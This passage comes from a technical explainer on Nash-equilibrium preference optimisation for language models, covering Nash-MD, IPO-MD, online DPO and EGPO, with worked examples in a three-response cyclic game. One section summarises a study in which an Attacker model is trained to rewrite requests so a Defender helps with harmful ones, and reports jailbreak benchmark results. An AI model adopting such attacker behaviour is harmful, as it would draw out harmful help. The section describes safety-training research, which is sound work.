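Munos and colleagues let the step size decrease as η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), counting from t = 0. Write K_t for KL(π_τ*‖π_t). The theorem becomes

K_{t+1} ≤ t/(t+2) · K_t + 8/( τ²(t+2)² )

At t = 0 the first term vanishes and K_1 ≤ 2/τ². Now suppose that K_t ≤ 8/(τ²(t+1)). Substituting this in gives

K_{t+1} ≤ (8/τ²) [ t/((t+1)(t+2)) + 1/(t+2)² ]

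Replacing 1/(t+2)² with the larger 1/((t+1)(t+2)) turns the bracket into 1/(t+2). So K_{t+1} ≤ 8/(τ²(t+2)), and by induction

KL(π_τ*‖π_T) ≤ 8/( τ²(T+1) )

The starting policy does not appear in the bound because the first step discards it. The reference's share η_tτ starts at 1 and falls to 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, so the first opponent is the reference policy alone, and π_1 is the regularised best response to it. As the share shrinks toward zero, the opponent approaches the current policy, which is why the limit is the exact equilibrium of the regularised game.

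The bound is very loose in the three-response game. At τ = 0.1 the first three step sizes are 10, 6.7 and 5, and the divergence rises from 0.0495 to 0.0649, then falls to 0.0436 and 0.0275. After those three steps the theorem guarantees only that the divergence is below 200. The reference policy's divergence, before any training, is already at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 here. This is because the equilibrium policy must do at least as well as the reference in the regularised game, so P(π_τ* ≻ π_ref) − τ KL(π_τ*‖π_ref) ≥ 1/2, and a win rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem improves on that figure only after about 16/τ steps, here 160, and needs about 80,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of 0.01.

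For a constant step size, subtract 2η/τ from both sides of the theorem's inequality:

K_{t+1} − 2η/τ ≤ (1−ητ) ( K_t − 2η/τ )

The bound's excess over 2η/τ shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the bound never goes below 2η/τ. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, this floor is 20, although the policy settles at a divergence of about 0.0003. A smaller η lowers the floor but slows the approach. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 at τ = 0.1, one can set the floor to half that value, which requires η = 0.00025 and about 87,000 steps from the uniform start, no better than the decreasing schedule.

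These bounds are loose partly because they rely on a general-purpose lemma. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma lets us replace 2η² with η²/8. Every bound above then falls by a constant factor of sixteen, to 1/(2τ²(T+1)) for the decreasing schedule and a floor of η/(8τ) for the constant step.

### Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks

Nobody can carry out the tabular update on a language model, because it requires a win rate for every possible text. Nash-MD-PG replaces it with a *policy gradient*, an estimate from sampled responses of how the model's parameters θ should change to raise its payoff. For each prompt, the trainer samples a response y from the current model π_θ and an opponent's response y′ from the mixture. The preference model compares them, and the parameters move in the direction

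∇_θ log π_θ(y) · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

If the bracket is positive, the update makes y more likely. The last term is the KL penalty, which counts against responses that are much more probable under the current model than under the reference. The gradient omits the mixture's dependence on θ, so each update holds the opponent fixed.

The 1/2 is a *baseline*. Subtracting a constant from the payoff leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since ∇_θ log π_θ(y) averages to zero over the model's own responses, but it can greatly reduce the noise. In the three-response game at the uniform policy, it cuts the variance of a single-sample gradient about ninefold. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network to predict a suitable baseline. Nash-MD-PG gets a good one for free, because the game's symmetry already says that evenly matched players win half the time.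 (With λ above zero the two players are not quite evenly matched, so 1/2 is only close to the average payoff.)

The KL term is a sum over tokens, and a token cannot affect the terms before it. Leaving those earlier terms out of each token's gradient further reduces noise for long responses. Munos and colleagues also describe a version without a preference model, in which a person compares y with y′ and the 0-or-1 verdict replaces P(y ≻ y′). This avoids the errors of a learned preference model, but it requires a person to judge every pair during training.

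Nash-MD-PG approximates Nash-MD. The tabular update solves the inner maximisation exactly before forming a new mixture, while Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step. Munos and colleagues say that a more faithful version would keep the mixture fixed for several gradient steps. The step itself also differs. For a tabular policy, mirror descent raises θ_y by η times the win rate of response y, whereas the ordinary policy gradient also multiplies the change by π(y), so a good but rare response gains probability much more slowly.

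Another difference turns out to be harmless. Nash-MD penalises divergence from the mixture and Nash-MD-PG penalises divergence from the reference. With the mixture q held fixed,

KL(π‖q) = (1−λ) KL(π‖π_θ) + λ KL(π‖π_ref) + constant

At π = π_θ the first term is at its minimum and contributes no gradient, so for a single step, a pull toward the mixture is the same as a pull toward the reference that is λ times as strong. If λ = ητ, this matches the penalty in the formula above up to a factor of η.

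But Nash-MD-PG lets the user tune λ independently of τ and the learning rate, instead of setting λ = ητ. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their summarisation runs and got their best results with λ between 0.125 and 0.375. Under the theorem's rule, even λ = 0.125 would mean a step size of 15.6. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover these runs, even apart from their use of a neural network.

### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

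The opponent's response should be sampled from the geometric mixture of two models' distributions over whole responses. Sampling from this mixture exactly is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Choosing one of the two models at random to write the response doesn't work either, because that samples from an arithmetic average of their probabilities.

Nash-MD-PG instead mixes the two models at every token. Both models compute *logits* from the prompt and the text so far. These are the raw scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The trainer averages the two sets of logits with weights 1−λ and λ, applies the softmax and samples a token. This samples from the exact geometric mixture of the two next-token distributions. Over a whole response, however, the product of these token-level mixtures generally differs from the geometric mixture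 of the two models' distributions over whole responses.

Suppose that in the three-response game B and C begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. Let the current policy be (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), the reference (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), and λ = 1/2. The exact mixture weights each response by the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two models. The weights are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, which normalize to 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875. The token-by-token mixture gives each opening token probability 0.5, because both models do. After the token shared by B and C, the current policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the mixture splits evenly and the result is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

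The two methods differ because the token-level method rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every position, by an amount that depends on the text so far, while the exact mixture rescales only once, at the end. Under the exact mixture, a beginning therefore loses probability when the two models assign different probabilities to what follows it. In the example, A is more likely under the exact mixture because the models differ on what follows the other opening token. Reproducing this while sampling would require calculating, at each token, how much the models differ over every possible continuation.

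The two methods agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the mixture reduces to a single model. Between those values, small differences can accumulate over a long response. Munos and colleagues left analyzing this gap to future work, so it is unknown how much the opponent in their experiments differs from the one in the theorem.

### The extreme settings and Nash-EMA-PG

At λ = 0 the opponent is the current policy, so Nash-MD-PG becomes self-play. With the KL penalty, self-play is the gradient counterpart of regularised mirror descent, whose tabular form approaches the regularised equilibrium for small enough steps, as the previous section showed. Munos and colleagues do not expect self-play to converge in the last iterate, even for a tabular policy. That seems too pessimistic when τ > 0, but their warning applies at τ = 0, where the policy spirals outward.

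At λ = 1 the opponent is the reference policy throughout training. P(y ≻ π_ref) is then a fixed score, so the problem is no longer a game and the optimum is the regularised best response to the reference. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, this best response is (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), and a rival that always answers A wins 54.2% of comparisons against it. The corresponding figure for the regularised equilibrium is 52.2%. Lowering τ reduces the rival's advantage against the equilibrium but increases it against the best response to the reference. At the τ = 0.008 of the summarisation runs, the best response to the uniform policy answers A almost every time and so loses 60% of comparisons to C. A model trained to beat a fixed opponent may therefore still be exploited by another rival.

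Nash-EMA-PG keeps the same gradient and changes the opponent again, to a model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the current model's past weights. After each update the trainer sets

θ̄_t = (1−κ) θ_t + κ θ̄_{t−1}

where κ is close to 1. (The formula as Munos and colleagues print it has the initial weights θ_0 in place of θ̄_{t−1}, which would not be a moving average, though they describe it as one.) They tried κ = 0.999 and κ = 0.9995, which average over roughly the last 1,000 and 2,000 updates of a 10,000-step run. At κ = 0 the method is self-play, and at κ = 1 the opponent stays at the initial model, which in their experiments was also the reference.

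The idea comes from fictitious play, but it replaces the average of past policies with a policy whose weights are averaged, which is easier to compute. Munos and colleagues cite earlier deep-learning work in which this was a reasonable approximation, but they prove no convergence result for it. They tested both the final model and the averaged one.

### Nash-MD in the TRL library

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after pre-training, includes an implementation of Nash-MD. Its documentation page, *Nash-MD Trainer*, credits the code to a group that includes Daniele Calandriello, one of the inventors of Nash-MD, and Daniil Tiapkin, who later worked on Nash Prox. The trainer's `mixture_coef` is λ and its `beta` is τ. By default λ is 0.5, above the range that worked best in the summarisation runs. Users can instead give a list of values, one per epoch, so that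 λ decreases during training as the theorem requires, though only in coarse steps.

In late 2025, Hugging Face moved the Nash-MD trainer to TRL's experimental module, where features may change or disappear in any release (*Releases*). Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that promotion to the stable part depends on how much people use a method relative to the effort of maintaining it. Hugging Face still listed the trainer as experimental in August 2026.

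A change in the trainer's inputs matters more for the theory. In September 2025, Hugging Face's example used PairRM, the preference model from the SPPO experiments, as a pairwise judge and offered a reward model as an alternative. The August 2026 version of the trainer accepts only a reward model. When Hugging Face announced version 1.0 of the library, it wrote that the general interface for judges "was never really used".

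If the trainer turns the reward model's scores into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, it loses the cycles. The reward model fitted to uniform data from the three-response game gives a regularised equilibrium of (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) at τ = 0.1, whereas the true preferences give (0.437, 0.196, 0.367). λ makes no difference here, because the reward model puts A's win rate 0.1 above B's and C's against every opponent. Anyone who wants to train on cyclic preferences has to modify the current version of the trainer.

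The TRL trainer has also had a bug in how it builds the mixture. The GitHub issue *NashMD trainer sampling policy wrong*, which zhourunlong reported for TRL 0.13.0, concerns training with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that people often train in place of the full model to save memory. To save more memory, the library can obtain the reference model by switching the adapter off. The sampling code left the adapter on, so it mixed the current policy with itself, and the method became self-play whatever value the user chose for λ. In April 2026 the report still had no linked fix. Published comparisons that used TRL with adapters need to be checked, because their Nash-MD baseline may have been self-play.

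## Online IPO and IPO-MD: the same equilibrium from a regression loss

In Nash-MD-PG, the current model and an opponent each write a response, but the update directly changes only the probability of the current model's response. Calandriello and colleagues reach the same stationary points with a squared loss that updates the probabilities of both responses at once. They started from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for fixed datasets that doesn't involve a game, and changed only where the responses come from.

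### Offline IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to train a policy directly on recorded comparisons, without a reward model. If μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, the objective is

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

This is one player's problem in the regularised game with the opponent fixed at μ, so the optimum is the regularised best response, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ)/τ ).

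Reinforcement learning could maximise this objective, but it would need an estimate of each response's win rate against μ. IPO gets around this by working with pairs. Let h(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability. At the optimum, any two responses satisfy

h(y) − h(y′) = [ P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ] / τ

because the normalising constant cancels. For a recorded pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the IPO loss is

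( h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

The target is 1/(2τ) for every pair, however close the contest, but because raters disagree, the average target still depends on how close it is. If y beats y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′), the target for h(y) − h(y′) is +1/(2τ) in that share of the records and −1/(2τ) in the rest, which averages to [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2]/τ. The least-squares fit then averages over opponents drawn from μ, so h(y) = [P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2]/τ, up to a constant.

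In the three-response game with τ = 0.1 and uniform μ and π_ref, the average targets are 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for C over A. No values of h can match all three, because the three differences must sum to zero and the targets sum to 6. The best fit gives A a lead of 1 over both B and C. The resulting policy is (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), the same as the best response to the uniform policy in the last section. Reward-model RLHF on the same data put 96.6% of the probability on A because it uses Bradley-Terry scores, where A leads the others by 0.405, while A's lead in average win rate is only 0.1.

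This bounded scale was the main reason for inventing IPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier method that also trains on recorded pairs, minimises −log σ( τh(y_w) − τh(y_l) ) and has the same optimum as reward-model RLHF. If raters always prefer the first of two responses, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the policy moves all its probability to the first response whatever the value of τ. With IPO and uniform sampling, the first response ends up with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Small datasets make this problem common, because a response that appears only once or twice may have won or lost every time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one comparison per pair, in a consistent order. DPO ended up always choosing the top response for every τ, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was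 large.

Offline IPO has a unique solution only if μ covers the same responses as π_ref. For example, if the possible responses are A, B and C, and C never appears in the data, the loss determines the ratio of A's probability to B's but does not determine C's probability.

### Drawing the responses from the current policy

Online IPO keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the current policy π, and a preference model judges them. The trainer applies a *stop-gradient* to the sampling, treating the sampled responses as fixed data and differentiating only the squared term. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by changing which pairs the policy samples, and the equilibrium would generally no longer be stationary.

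The stationary point of online IPO follows from the offline result. At each step, the online gradient equals the offline gradient with μ = π, and the offline gradient is zero only if π is the best response to μ. Setting μ = π in this best-response condition gives the fixed-point equation of the regularised game, whose only solution is the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimiser of the online IPO objective, but "stationary point" is more accurate because the data distribution changes with the policy, so there is no fixed function to minimise.

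They also show that the expected gradient points in the same direction as self-play, even away from the equilibrium. For one pair, averaging the loss over the verdict gives, up to a constant,

[ h(y) − h(y′) ]² − (2/τ) [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ] [ h(y) − h(y′) ]

The gradient of this is

−(2/τ) f(y, y′) [ ∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′) ], where f(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ[ h(y) − h(y′) ]

Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of both factors, so the two terms in the bracket contribute equally on average. It is enough to keep the first and double it. Averaging f over y′ leaves P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τh(y) plus a constant, and the constant drops out because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The expected gradient is therefore

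−(4/τ) E_{y∼π} [ ∇ log π(y) ( P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τh(y) ) ]

Apart from the factor −4/τ, this is the Nash-MD-PG gradient at λ = 0, which is self-play. Descending the IPO loss raises the payoff against a frozen copy of the current model. (Calandriello and colleagues have 2/τ, because their calculation includes only one of the two possible verdicts for each ordered pair. The direction is the same.)

The two methods still differ in noise. Self-play uses a sampled pair to update one response, while online IPO's *contrastive* update raises one response's probability and lowers the other's. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the contrastive estimate has no more variance than the self-play estimate if a certain condition on the policy and preferences holds. The condition seems unnecessary when both estimates use the same f. The contrastive estimate is then the average of two equally noisy estimates,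 one for each order of the pair, and such an average is never noisier than either alone. When their condition holds, the variance at least halves. In the three-response game at the uniform policy, the condition fails but the variance still falls by about a quarter.

### Why online DPO stops elsewhere

One might expect the same trick to turn DPO into an equilibrium method. For online DPO, a stationary policy that gives every response positive probability satisfies

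P(y ≻ π) = E_{y′∼π} [ σ( τh(y) − τh(y′) ) ]

for every response y. The corresponding condition for online IPO is P(y ≻ π) = 1/2 + E_{y′∼π}[ τh(y) − τh(y′) ]. DPO therefore has a logistic curve where IPO has a straight line.

When there are two responses and the first wins with probability p, online IPO settles at a log-ratio of (p − 1/2)/τ and online DPO at log( p/(1−p) )/τ. At p = 0.8, these are 0.3/τ and 1.386/τ. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in this case only at p = 1/2. With more responses, they can also agree by symmetry. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, the uniform policy is a stationary point of both. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

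Online DPO still takes cycles into account. The logistic curve has slope 1/4 near zero, so when all the win rates against the policy are close to one half, online DPO at strength τ has nearly the same stationary point as online IPO at τ/4. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, this point is about (0.378, 0.158, 0.464), which matches the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.025 to three decimal places. The approximation fails when one response nearly always wins, because DPO's log-ratio then grows without bound. In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation runs, the best τ was 5 for online DPO and 1 for online IPO. That ratio is roughly in line with the factor of four, though they tried only five values.

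### IPO-MD

IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to pairs of responses sampled from Nash-MD's opponent, the geometric mixture q of the current and reference policies, with weight λ on the reference policy and a stop-gradient on the sampling. It reduces to online IPO at λ = 0 and to offline IPO on data from the reference policy at λ = 1. Calandriello and colleagues sample from q by mixing logits token by token, which only approximates the mixture, as in Nash-MD-PG.

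The two methods have gradients in these directions:

- Nash-MD-PG: E_{y∼π} [ ∇ log π(y) G(y) ]
- IPO-MD: E_{y∼q} [ ∇ log π(y) ( G(y) − E_q[G] ) ]

where G(y) = P(y ≻ q) − 1/2 − τh(y). IPO-MD also has a positive factor of 4/τ in front. Nash-MD-PG is *on-policy*, since it updates only responses that the current model wrote. IPO-MD is *off-policy*, since it learns from responses that another distribution wrote.

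Calandriello and colleagues omit the average E_q[G] from their Proposition 5.1 because they take ∇ log π(y) to average to zero over samples from q. That is true for samples from π, but not in general for samples from q, because the mixture's normalising constant also depends on the model's parameters. For a tabular policy, the average of ∇ log π(y) over q is q − π. Without E_q[G], the formula would usually not be zero at the method's stationary point. The algorithm is unaffected, because subtracting one response from the other in the loss centres G.

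For a tabular policy, both gradients are zero when G is the same for every response, that is, when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ q)/τ )

Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD therefore have the same stationary policy for a given τ and λ. This policy is a regularised best response to a mixture of itself and the reference policy.

### The shifted equilibrium

Unless λ is zero, this policy is generally not the equilibrium of the original game, but the mixture is the equilibrium of a nearby one. To see this, raise both sides of the last equation to the power 1−λ and multiply by π_ref(y)^λ. The left side becomes q(y), up to normalisation, and the powers of π_ref on the right combine:

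q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1−λ) P(y ≻ q)/τ )

This is the equilibrium equation with τ/(1−λ) in place of τ. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.125, the mixture is the equilibrium at strength 0.114. The results for the three-response game at τ = 0.1 are:

| λ | Trained policy π (A, B, C) | Mixture q (A, B, C) | Strength for which q is the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.437, 0.196, 0.367) | same as π | 0.1 |
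| 0.125 | (0.452, 0.191, 0.357) | (0.438, 0.206, 0.356) | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | (0.511, 0.181, 0.308) | (0.422, 0.251, 0.327) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | infinite |

As λ grows, the opponent gives B more probability, so the trained policy gives A more. The shift is small at λ = 0.125, where the policy's divergence from the intended equilibrium is about 0.0004, but plainly visible at TRL's default of λ = 0.5.

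This also explains why tabular Nash-MD levels off at a constant step size. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in its log-probability update and dividing by ητ gives the same stationary condition, with λ = ητ. At η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the mixture is the equilibrium for regularization strength 0.111, so the policy stops slightly off the equilibrium for strength 0.1. More training at that step size won't remove the error.

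One could instead keep λ constant, train at strength τ(1−λ), and deploy the mixture, which is then the exact equilibrium at τ. For τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.125, the training strength would be 0.0875. But deploying the mixture requires running two models for every token, and token-by-token mixing only approximates q.

### A stationary point is not a convergence rate

These results show where the updates stop and which direction they take, but they don't prove that training converges or give a rate. For a tabular policy, linearising the expected online IPO update shows that, for any τ > 0, it converges if it starts near the equilibrium and the steps are small enough. As with Nash-MD-PG, though, the pull on rare responses can be extremely weak.

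Convergence also depends on how far each round of training goes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that solves the IPO problem completely on each batch of self-generated data before collecting the next. With a fixed reference policy, each round is a full best response to the last policy. These rounds have the same fixed point as online IPO but, as noted earlier, do not converge in the three-response game at τ = 0.1. In a symmetric cycle where each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, the policy oscillates if τ is below a/√3. In general, the rounds converge if the spectral norm of P − 1/2 (the most that this matrix can stretch a vector) is below 2τ. The norm is 0.374 in the three-response game, so the rounds converge for any τ above 0.187. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.2 that Koriyama and Liang's condition requires.

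Mixing in responses from a fixed source can restore convergence. At τ = 0.1, the condition holds if at most 53% of the sampling comes from the current policy, but the policy then converges to a best response to the mixture instead of the equilibrium. Replacing the reference with the latest policy after every round turns the update into plain mirror descent with η = 1/τ, which spirals away from the equilibrium under cyclic preferences.

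The same paper reports simulations on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Across 118 cyclic matrices of four responses each, oscillations grew on average as τ fell or as the reference followed the policy more closely. The simulations iterate the formula without training a language model. The cycles come partly from how the matrices were built, which was by comparing each pair of responses on a single randomly chosen quality, such as one rating attribute. The simulations show that the instability isn't limited to rock-paper-scissors, but they are poor evidence of how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

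Trained models may also be far from the stationary point. Calandriello and colleagues got their best summarisation results with τ = 1 for online IPO and IPO-MD and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, so their experiments do not test whether IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG reach the same policy at the same settings. At τ = 1, the equilibrium can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to the reference policy. A policy within that limit wins at most 73% of comparisons against any rival that wins at least half of its own comparisons with the reference policy. Yet the online IPO model won 79% against a reward-model baseline chosen for its performance against the starting model. That model cannot have been at the equilibrium of the τ = 1 game unless the evaluation sampled at a low temperature or the code rescaled the log-probabilities.

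### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in December 2025) later used the IPO-MD loss in a game between two different models, an Attacker and a Defender, which are trained together. The Attacker rewrites a request while keeping its meaning, the Defender answers the rewritten version, and a judge model compares pairs of answers. The Defender is trained to help with benign requests and steer harmful ones toward safe, related information. The Attacker is trained to make the Defender help with harmful requests and deflect benign ones.

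The game is not zero-sum because an Attacker that won whenever the Defender lost could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues also keep the two models' weights separate because, they argue, a model able to write harmful attacks would be unsafe as a Defender.

They offer IPO-MD as a version of their method that needs no Bradley-Terry assumption. It can also learn from responses that the current model did not write, which lets them sample from a moving average of each model's past weights as a substitute for the geometric mixture. Their main variant samples the same way but uses the DPO loss.

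The equilibrium results above do not apply here, because the players have different tasks and the moving average does not mix in the reference policy. Paulus and colleagues argue separately that their game has a unique equilibrium. In their argument, the Defender's best answer can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the actual Defender sees only the rewritten request.

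They tested the variants on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The first two columns give the percentage of adversarial prompts from two safety benchmarks that drew harmful behaviour. Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness, and higher scores are better.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 55.5 |
| Trained with IPO-MD | 4.7 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
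| Trained with the DPO loss, averaged weights | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Trained with the DPO loss, current weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 51.5 |

IPO-MD did much better than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here uses a separate score for each answer, and about as well as the DPO loss with the same sampling. With the DPO loss, sampling from the current weights instead of the averaged ones raised the HarmBench figure from 4.7% to 19.9%. The choice of sampling therefore mattered far more in these runs than the choice between the squared and logistic losses.

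## EGPO: an extragradient method as two gradient steps

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in March 2025, updates the policy against a prediction of the next policy, whereas Nash-MD updates it against a mixture of the current policy and the reference. EGPO converges exactly to the regularised equilibrium, while Nash-MD with a constant step size ends slightly away from it. For a tabular policy, each of EGPO's two updates is one gradient step on a variant of the IPO loss.

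### The trial step

Korpelevich (1976) introduced the extragradient method in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*. In a saddle-point problem, one player chooses x to minimise a function while another chooses y to maximise it. The plain gradient method moves both players at once, each along its own gradient. Korpelevich noted that, apart from degenerate cases, this method does not converge for any step size on bilinear functions, which include the payoffs of matrix games. The extragradient method first takes a trial step and computes the gradient at the trial point. It then returns to the starting point and takes a step from there using the new gradient.

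The function xy is the smallest example. Its saddle point is (0, 0). A plain gradient step replaces x with x − ηy and y with y + ηx, which multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η². The extragradient method treats that point as a trial,

x̃ = x − ηy, ỹ = y + ηx

and then moves from the original point with the trial values:

x_new = x − ηỹ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx̃ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

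The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

For instance, if the players start at (1, 0) with η = 1/2, the gradient points straight up, at a right angle to the line from the saddle point, so a plain step takes them further from the saddle point, to (1, 0.5). The gradient there points partly to the left. Applying it from (1, 0) instead leads to (0.75, 0.5), which reduces the squared distance to the saddle point from 1 to 0.8125. This works because the players circle the saddle point, so the direction from slightly further round the circle points inward when applied from the starting point.

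Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain the extragradient method as an approximation to the *proximal point method*, which moves each player along the gradient at the point where the step will end. On xy this means solving x_new = x − ηy_new and y_new = y + ηx_new together, which multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²), so the distance shrinks however large η is. The proximal step is easy to solve here but usually hard, because the new point appears on both sides of the equations. The extragradient method replaces the new point on the right-hand side with the trial point. It multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which matches the first three terms of the expansion of 1/(1 + η²).

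Korpelevich proved convergence for smooth functions that are convex in x and concave in y, provided η is below 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. For a bilinear game with a unique saddle point, the error eventually shrinks geometrically. The best rate in the proof depends on the ratio between the slowest and fastest rotations in the game. If the slowest is a tenth as fast as the fastest, the squared distance to the saddle point is guaranteed to fall by only 0.25% a step, compared with 25% when they are equal. Korpelevich found no advantage in the trial step for ordinary minimisation, because the plain gradient method also converges and allows steps twice as long.

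### From Korpelevich to preference games

Korpelevich's algorithm for matrix games adds the gradient directly to the players' strategies and resets any negative entry to zero. This update does not work for a language model, which computes its probabilities with a softmax over the possible next tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that methods that adjust probabilities directly have to project the result back onto the set of valid distributions, which is intractable for a neural network.

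Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, replaced the additive step with a multiplicative one. They studied two-player zero-sum games in which each player also receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its strategy. Up to a constant, this is the regularised game with a uniform reference policy. They began with an implicit update, the counterpart of the proximal point method. In the notation of the preference game it is

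π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) )

Each new policy is computed with itself as the opponent. At η = 1/τ the old policy drops out and the formula becomes the fixed-point equation, so a single step would reach the equilibrium. But computing that step requires already knowing its result. Cen and colleagues therefore predict π_{t+1} with one step of regularised mirror descent and use the prediction as the opponent. They call this the *predictive update*.

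Their method needs a separate prediction and update for each player. The preference game is symmetric, so one policy can play both sides, as in SPO, and Zhou and colleagues keep only one. For a tabular policy with parameters θ, EGPO is

- trial: θ̃ = (1−ητ) θ_t + ητ θ_ref + η P π_t
- update: θ_{t+1} = (1−ητ) θ_t + ητ θ_ref + η P π̃

where π̃ is the policy with parameters θ̃. The first line alone is regularised mirror descent. The second repeats it from the same starting point, but with win rates against the trial policy.

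The look-ahead applies only to the win rates. Both lines compute the pull toward the reference at θ_t, whereas Korpelevich's method and its later generalisation, Mirror Prox, would also recompute that pull at the trial point. Cen and colleagues point out that keeping it at θ_t gives a simpler formula and a cleaner proof.

EGPO can stop only at the regularised equilibrium, whatever the step size. If θ_{t+1} = θ_t, subtracting the update line from the trial line gives θ̃ − θ_t = ηP(π_t − π̃). Multiplying both sides by π̃ − π_t and summing over responses makes the right side zero, because (π̃ − π_t)ᵀP(π̃ − π_t) = 0 for any two policies (the same cancellation proved the equilibrium unique). The left side becomes KL(π̃‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π̃), which is zero only if the trial and current policies are equal. The update line then reduces to θ_t = θ_ref + Pπ_t/τ, the equilibrium condition.

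### One iteration in the three-response game

With τ = 0.1, η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the method starts at the reference, where all the θ values are zero. The trial step is therefore the same as the first mirror-descent step and gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322).

Against the trial policy, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.5644, 0.4576 and 0.4712. B's win rate is now lower than C's because the trial policy plays A more often, and A beats B but loses to C. Applying these win rates from the uniform start gives (0.356, 0.320, 0.324). Compared with the trial policy, A's probability barely changes, but some probability moves from B to C. Mirror descent doesn't separate B from C until its second step.

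With EGPO, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls from 0.0495 to 0.0391 after one iteration and 0.0308 after two. Regularised mirror descent reaches 0.0402 and 0.0327. But EGPO computes win rates twice per iteration, and in this example mirror descent reduces the divergence more for the same number of win-rate computations. Near the equilibrium, one iteration of EGPO shrinks the divergence by about 20%, while two steps of mirror descent shrink it by about 33%.

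The look-ahead is worth the extra gradient step when the pull toward the reference is weak. If we linearise both updates near the equilibrium at τ = 0.01, regularised mirror descent shrinks the divergence by at most 1% a step, whatever the step size. EGPO shrinks it by 3% at η = 1 and by about 38% at η = 7, a step size at which mirror descent moves away from the equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated games, where EGPO's advantage over the other methods was largest at τ = 0.01.

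### The convergence theorem

Zhou and colleagues allow for errors in the win rates. In each of the two updates, every response's estimated win rate contains noise with mean zero and variance proxy σ², which means that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ². The noise is independent across responses. If |Y| is the number of possible responses and η is at most 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), their Theorem 1 gives, for any starting policy,

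E[ KL(π_τ*‖π_T) ] ≤ (1−ητ)^T KL(π_τ*‖π_0) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ

With exact win rates, the last term is zero and the newest policy converges linearly. The same theorem bounds the trial policy's divergence, the KL divergence in the other direction and the regularised duality gap. These bounds shrink at the same rate but have larger constants. Another theorem uses a small τ to extend the analysis to the original game.

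In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, the convergence guarantee holds for step sizes η up to about 0.14. At that limit, the guaranteed reduction in the divergence is 1.4% per iteration, so cutting it to a thousandth takes about 490 iterations. At η = 1, seven times the limit, it takes about 30.

### Why the divergence shrinks

The proof starts from the update line. At the equilibrium θ* = θ_ref + Pπ_τ*/τ, up to a constant. Using this to eliminate θ_ref gives

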